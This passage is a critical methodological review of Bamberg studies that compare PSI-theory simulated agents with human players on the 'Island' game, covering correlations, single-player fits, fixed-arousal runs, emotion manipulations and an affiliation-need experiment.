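People and the varied agents found almost exactly the same number of nucleotides, but the agents carried out a third fewer successful manipulations. Elkady's standard deviations for the separate groups are inconsistent with those for all 40 participants, so an exact test isn't possible. Even with the larger standard deviation for the whole sample, t is about 5, so the difference in manipulations is very unlikely to be due to chance.

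The correlation doesn't show this difference. Dörner and Starker don't explain how they computed it, and each of the likely methods has a serious problem. A canonical correlation normally takes two sets of measurements on the same cases and weights each measurement so that the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. To use it here, they would have had to pair each person with an agent. With only 20 pairs and eight weights on each side, even two sets of random numbers usually produce a canonical correlation above .9.

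The figure may instead reflect the shape of the two average profiles. An ordinary correlation between the columns for people and varied agents is about .93. Moves, approaches and manipulations run to hundreds, whereas breakdowns are in single digits, so any profile with high values for the frequent measures and low values for the rare ones will correlate highly with the human one. For example, a made-up player with 300 for each of the five frequent measures and 50 for each of the other three, including breakdowns, would reach .97, which is higher than the agents' correlation.

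The same problem appears in real runs of the "survival" agents. They moved more than twice as often as the average person, yet their correlation with the people was slightly higher than that of the varied agents. They also differed from the four players they were supposed to imitate. Those players made 230 successful moves and had 2.75 breakdowns, whereas the agents made 603 and had 4.85. Only the nucleotides were similar, at 67 for the players and 64 for the agents.

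Elkady takes the high correlations as evidence that PSI can simulate different strategies and personalities, and suggests that the theory can help predict behaviour in uncertain environments. The design doesn't support the claim about prediction, because Elkady chose the agents' settings to imitate these same people and gave agents longer or shorter runs to match fast and slow players. This is retrodiction, in which a researcher adjusts a model until it reproduces behaviour already observed. BioLab's test was stronger in this respect because its settings were random.

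This allowed a lot of freedom, as one group of six players shows. They concentrated on nucleotides and paid little attention to the robot. The first agents meant to imitate them found 97 nucleotides, close to the players' 100, but had 12.65 breakdowns against the players' 6.17. In a second version, Elkady cut the increment settings for hunger and thirst from 0.009 to 0.001 and lengthened the runs. Breakdowns fell to 5.2, but successful moves rose from 317 to 381, further from the players' 318. Elkady presents the two versions as slightly different personalities with the same strategy. Neither version was used to predict new players, so a reader can't tell whether they differ in personality or just fit the original players better or worse.

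A stricter analysis would put all eight measures on a common scale, for example by dividing each by how much people vary on it, and check whether each agent resembled its own player more than it resembled the other 19. This would test whether the settings capture anything specific to each player, which a comparison of averages cannot do.

These evaluations all came from Bamberg, where Dörner supervised Elkady's dissertation and was its first examiner. Bach and his collaborators, who were outside the group, valued its comparisons with people but considered the software unsuitable for independent experiments.

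### Moving on or looking closer

The clearest difference between people and agents is how they divided their effort. A longer game raises all the counts, so the comparison here uses the number of times players manipulated objects per successful move. The averages work out at 2.2 for people and 1.6 for agents in Detje's later comparison, and 2.2 for people and 1.4 for the varied agents in Elkady's data.

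Part of Detje's gap again depends on which group of people is chosen, since the ratio was about 2.0 in the ordinary game and 1.7 among those thinking aloud. But the gap is larger in Elkady's study, where participants had no special instructions to describe or question what they did. The agents' lower interest in objects therefore does not seem to be only a side effect of how the experimenters had people talk.

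In Elkady's experiment, people and the varied agents tried to move about equally often (618 and 624 times, counting failures), so the evidence that agents prefer to travel is weaker than it first appears. The agents got further because 52% of their attempts succeeded, compared with 43% for people. They may have remembered blocked paths better or stuck to routes they knew. The agents clearly tried to handle objects less often than people did, 454 times compared with 597.

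There are several possible reasons. People recognise rocks and dunes from ordinary life, and may expect them to hide something even after a first failure. The instructions also told them that they were looking for hidden treasure. The agents' settings might have given too little weight to examining things nearby, in which case the theory could stay as it is. Or people may have a kind of curiosity about objects that the theory doesn't yet describe. The comparisons don't show which explanation is right, and the explanations would require quite different changes to the program.

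This difference is more relevant to PSI than the similar scores are, because the theory is meant to explain decisions such as whether to examine another rock or leave for the next place.

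## Fitting single players and changing the agents or the task

Averages can't show whether the program decides as any one person does, so the Bamberg group also tried to reproduce single players. Dörner did this in a conference paper, *The Simulation of Extreme Forms of Behaviour* (2000), which Detje summarises in the documentation of the Island. Dörner adjusted only the program's personality parameters until a run resembled a particular person's game.

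### One player, one run

Detje's example is a participant code-named "RoMa2". Two charts, one for RoMa2 and one for the PSI run that imitates RoMa2, show changes of place, manipulations, breakdowns and nucleotides over four stretches of play. Detje considers the match very good and reports that Dörner achieved such a match for several participants. The settings that mattered included how much competence rises after success and falls after failure, because these amounts determine how soon a player gives up.

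Matching the course of a game is harder than matching its final score, and the fits show that one program can produce quite different games. But the program has many settings to adjust. A settings file for a slightly later version, which Detje prints in another paper, contains 26 numbers: two for memory, three for each of seven needs, and one each for arousal, resolution level and selection threshold. One of the needs was normally switched off, which leaves 23, more than the 16 values in the chart for RoMa2. Dörner may have changed just a few settings, but Detje's summary doesn't list them, so a reader can't tell how much of the match comes from the theory and how much from adjusting the settings.

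Chance also affects the result. The program uses random numbers for choices such as its first action or direction, so a second run with the same settings can go differently. The average and spread of many runs would show whether the settings reproduce RoMa2 or whether one run matched by chance.

Elkady later fitted two more players, using separate parameters for each. Participant XXVIII tried to keep the robot's needs in balance, while participant XXXVIII followed a stereotyped routine. The dissertation also reproduces two fits that Dörner published in 2003, one to an "emotional" player and one to a "cool" one.

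### Retrodiction and prediction

Dörner and colleagues count a successful retrodiction as evidence for their theory, and point out that psychology has hardly any detailed explanations of complex behaviour, even after the fact. But they admit that one can always suspect the theorist of fitting the theory, more or less consciously, to known data, so they rank it below prediction, though above mere plausibility.

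Researchers could test predictions about groups by putting people and agents into a new world and checking whether both make the same mistakes, take equally long to start avoiding dangerous places and settle into the same routines. Predicting how an individual will play is more demanding. The researchers would have to estimate the person's settings from one game, write them down, and use them to predict a second game before the person plays it. The prediction would also have to be more accurate than simple guesses, such as that the person will score the same as last time or play like the average participant.

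The group had data for a modest version of this test. Dörner could have estimated RoMa2's settings from the first two stretches of play and predicted the other two, and Elkady followed both individual players through four sessions. Dörner and colleagues say that PSI can predict individuals and cite their colleague Harald Schaub's work on modelling personality, but the fits to RoMa2 and to Elkady's players are all retrodictions. Dörner and Starker blur the distinction between prediction and retrodiction when they write that several experiments had predicted human behaviour satisfactorily. Their example is the experiment with the correlation of .88, in which Elkady had set the agents to imitate the players.

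### Agents with fixed arousal

Dörner and Starker also tested the role of emotion in the theory by removing it. They reran the same 20 agents with arousal and resolution level fixed at a medium value, so that neither could respond to the agents' needs. The table gives their t-tests. A positive t means that the free agents, whose arousal and resolution level could change, had the higher average.

| Measure | t | Degrees of freedom |
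|---|---|---|
| Successful moves | 2.92 | 38 |
| Failed moves | 1.34 | 38 |
| Places visited | −3.05 | 20.25 |
| Breakdowns | −7.96 | 36.21 |
| Objects approached | 1.76 | 38 |
| Successful manipulations | 20.33 | 20.20 |
| Failed manipulations | −2.71 | 38 |
| Nucleotides | 14.62 | 19.20 |

All the differences are significant except those for failed moves and objects approached. The free agents collected more nucleotides and broke down less. They made more successful moves but saw fewer places, so they must have returned more often to places they already knew. Dörner and Starker conclude that emotional regulation makes an agent more flexible, because it adapts behaviour to how uncertain the situation is and how well the agent is coping.

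These effects are large; the difference in breakdowns is about 2.5 standard deviations. The degrees of freedom for nucleotides are odd, however. In this form of the test, they drop towards 19 when one group of 20 varies far more than the other, and a value of 19.20 implies that one group's standard deviation was about 14 times the other's. The agents in one group must therefore have finished with almost identical totals, as if they had reached a limit or all fallen into the same routine. Dörner and Starker give no standard deviations and don't comment on this.

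They also treated the two sets of runs as independent groups, although the same 20 agents appear in both. A paired test, based on how each agent changed, would have been correct. The mistake probably makes little difference, since even under the least favourable assumptions the t value for breakdowns would fall only to about 5.6.

The choice of the fixed value matters much more. A medium level of arousal may not be the best constant level for this island, and the agents might have done well with a lower one. A fair test would try many fixed values and compare the free agents with the agents that had the best one. Elkady had also chosen the agents' other settings while the regulation was running, and Dörner and Starker don't mention readjusting them once it was off. The agents may have done badly partly because these settings no longer suited them.

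A further control would record how arousal changes during one agent's run and replay those changes in a different agent. The second agent's arousal would vary just as much, but at moments unrelated to its own needs. If this agent did as well as one whose arousal responds to its own needs, the variation would be useful in itself and the link to needs would be unnecessary.

Dörner and Starker call the fixed agents "without emotions", but by their description they fixed only arousal and resolution level. Certainty and competence could still rise and fall, and in PSI theory these levels also influence whether an agent explores, attacks or flees.

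This test shows that the regulation helps the program, but no people took part, so it leaves open whether emotions help people in the same way. It also doesn't show that the regulation makes the agent more human. The free agents broke down less often than people, and fixing arousal raised their breakdowns towards the human figure and perhaps past it. The free agents were also well below people on successful manipulations, and fixing arousal widened that gap.

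According to Dörner and Starker, Hille made the same change to a forerunner of the program in 1997 and found that "emotional" systems were generally more successful. That makes it less likely that the result depends on one version of the software. But Dörner and Starker give no figures from Hille's study, and it raises the same questions about the fixed value.

### Trying to make players angry or pleased

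The group also changed the game for human players, for instance by giving nucleotides to ten players and taking them from ten others to influence their emotions. Detje writes that the "anger" group received nucleotides and the "joy" group lost them, but this must be a slip. The data codes are −2 for anger and +2 for joy, and the final totals match them. After allowing for finds, breakdowns and debts, the anger group ended with about 4.5 nucleotides too few per player and the joy group with about 5.8 too many. At 20 pfennigs each, this was a loss or gain of roughly one mark per player.

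The two groups then played almost identically. Both averaged 6.5 breakdowns, and the anger group found 40.3 nucleotides, compared with 38.4 for the joy group. Detje attributes this to the game, which was so stressful that it probably masked the effect of the gifts and losses.

That may be right, but other explanations are just as likely. Detje lists dozens of recorded measures but no rating of mood, so it isn't clear that the players felt angry or pleased. One mark may have been too little to care about. With ten players in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, or some 22 nucleotides. The result is therefore weak evidence against PSI theory and no evidence for its account of emotion. Running agents with the same gifts and losses would have shown whether the theory predicts a difference.

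### An easier game with more breakdowns

Because the standard game was so stressful, the group made a milder version, "InselLight". It had no alarm for pressing needs and no reward sound, and its message after a breakdown was less harsh. The 20 people who played it found it more pleasant. On average, they collected more nucleotides than players of the ordinary game (52.85 against 44.9) but also had more breakdowns (7.75 against 5.9).

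At five nucleotides per breakdown, the extra breakdowns slightly outweighed the extra nucleotides found. If players varied about as much as in the later comparison with agents, the rise in breakdowns is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise in nucleotides found could be.

PSI theory would suggest the opposite, because less stress should lower arousal and raise the resolution level, leading to more careful planning and fewer accidents. But the milder version also removed the warning that James was running dry, which could cause breakdowns whatever the player's state of mind. People also played faster, making 144 successful moves in the hour, against 111 in the ordinary game. In both versions they lost a robot about once every 19 moves. To separate these influences, the group would have needed a version that kept the warning but made everything else milder.

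### Players who question themselves

Another comparison is between the ten players who regularly had to answer a list of questions about their own approach and the ten who only described what they saw and did.

| Average per player | Questioned themselves | Only commented | Ordinary game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotides found | 50.2 | 39.7 | 44.9 |
| Breakdowns | 6.3 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| Failed manipulations | 73.8 | 109.1 | 43.7 |

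Counting the five samples they started with and the penalties for lost robots, the self-questioners finished with a net total of about 24 nucleotides and the commenters with about three. With groups this small, the difference in nucleotides found could be due to chance, but the difference in breakdowns probably isn't.

The ordinary players had slightly fewer breakdowns than the self-questioners and found only five fewer nucleotides, so the results don't clearly show that self-reflection makes people better at the game. Much of the gap between the self-questioners and the commenters exists because the commenters did badly. Describing every step may have taken up their attention or occupied the inner speech that people normally use to plan.

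Either possibility is a problem for the program. At this stage the agent could not examine its own strategy, so a question about its strategy could not affect it, and it had no inner speech for a running commentary to disturb. Different settings could imitate each group, but they would not explain why changing the instructions has any effect. Bartl and Dörner had already suggested that the best BioLab players beat the agents because people reflect on how they think. This experiment tests that idea more directly, and Detje describes a follow-up project to enable PSI to understand and produce language.

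### An agent that wants company

The group's larger aim was to study societies of agents, but the agents had no reason to seek each other out. In a joint project with computer scientists in Stuttgart, Dörner and colleagues planned to give them a need for affiliation and see whether friendships, groups, altruism or conflicts would develop. Detje's *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* describes how this need works. Like a water tank, it has a level that slowly sinks. "Legitimacy signals" from other agents raise the level, and signals of rejection lower it. Among people, a smile, a hug or even a matching uniform can be a legitimacy signal, because it shows someone that they are welcome and can expect help.

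An agent would send these signals only when one of its own needs had just been met, so others could get signals by helping it. An agent in trouble could beg by promising signals in return. Detje expects attachment and jealousy to follow from the same rules. An agent that receives many signals from another will seek out that agent when lonely, just as it seeks out a hazel bush when hungry. If a third agent starts to receive those signals instead, getting rid of the rival may become a goal.

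None of this could happen yet, since the agent was still alone on the Island. As a substitute, Detje gave it a teddy bear and a new action, kissing, which satisfied the need completely. Each column of the table shows averages over 20 runs.

| Average per run | No need for company | Need, but no way to meet it | Need and one teddy | Need and eight teddies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful moves | 113.60 | 127.85 | 138.35 | 125.15 |
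| Places visited | 35.40 | 35.70 | 38.40 | 34.00 |
| Objects approached | 187.00 | 154.75 | 218.50 | 238.80 |
| Breakdowns | 6.75 | 6.85 | 6.40 | 6.00 |
| Nucleotides | 25.65 | 22.30 | 27.25 | 26.75 |
| Switches to another need before meeting the first | 12.80 | 4.25 | 9.55 | 14.50 |

Agents that could not meet the need moved around more and examined fewer objects. Detje explains that they soon knew nearby objects could not meet it and went to look elsewhere. The unmet need also rose to its maximum and stayed dominant, so the agents rarely switched to another need. When Detje added the kissing action but no teddy, failed manipulations rose from 163 to 188, because the agents had one more action that never worked. With a teddy on the island, they became more active overall, and they explored the most places when there was a single teddy, placed where they started.

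Detje fairly describes this as a check that the program matches the theory. He did not compare the agents with lonely people. He also repeated three of the conditions with new random numbers and compared each with its original. In each comparison, one of 44 measures differed significantly. For the agents without the need, that measure was the number of breakdowns, so it would be unwise to conclude from the table that eight teddies protect an agent from breaking down.

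The runs also exposed weaknesses unrelated to company. The agents without the new need found about 26 nucleotides, whereas those in the earlier comparison with people had found 38 on an island of the same size. Detje had modified the program slightly, and the runs may have differed in length, so the agents' close match with human scores did not automatically carry over to the next version.

The 20 agents without the need completed 82 plans, of which only one succeeded. Detje calls the agents' ability to plan alarmingly low and proposes that they also plan backwards from the goal. The agents also kept repeating actions that had already failed. Forgetting can hardly be the reason, because the printed settings give a forgetting rate of zero.

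Detje next planned a three-dimensional island where several agents could meet, help one another and compete. The version of the game for people already had a mode with other James robots, but these were passive. Elkady's dissertation includes a later simulation by Dörner and Gerdes (2005) that put social agents together, as mice instead of steam-driven robots. It tracked population growth and the number of friendships and enmities. It also compared a rough environment with one that had plenty of food and water, with particular attention to aggression.
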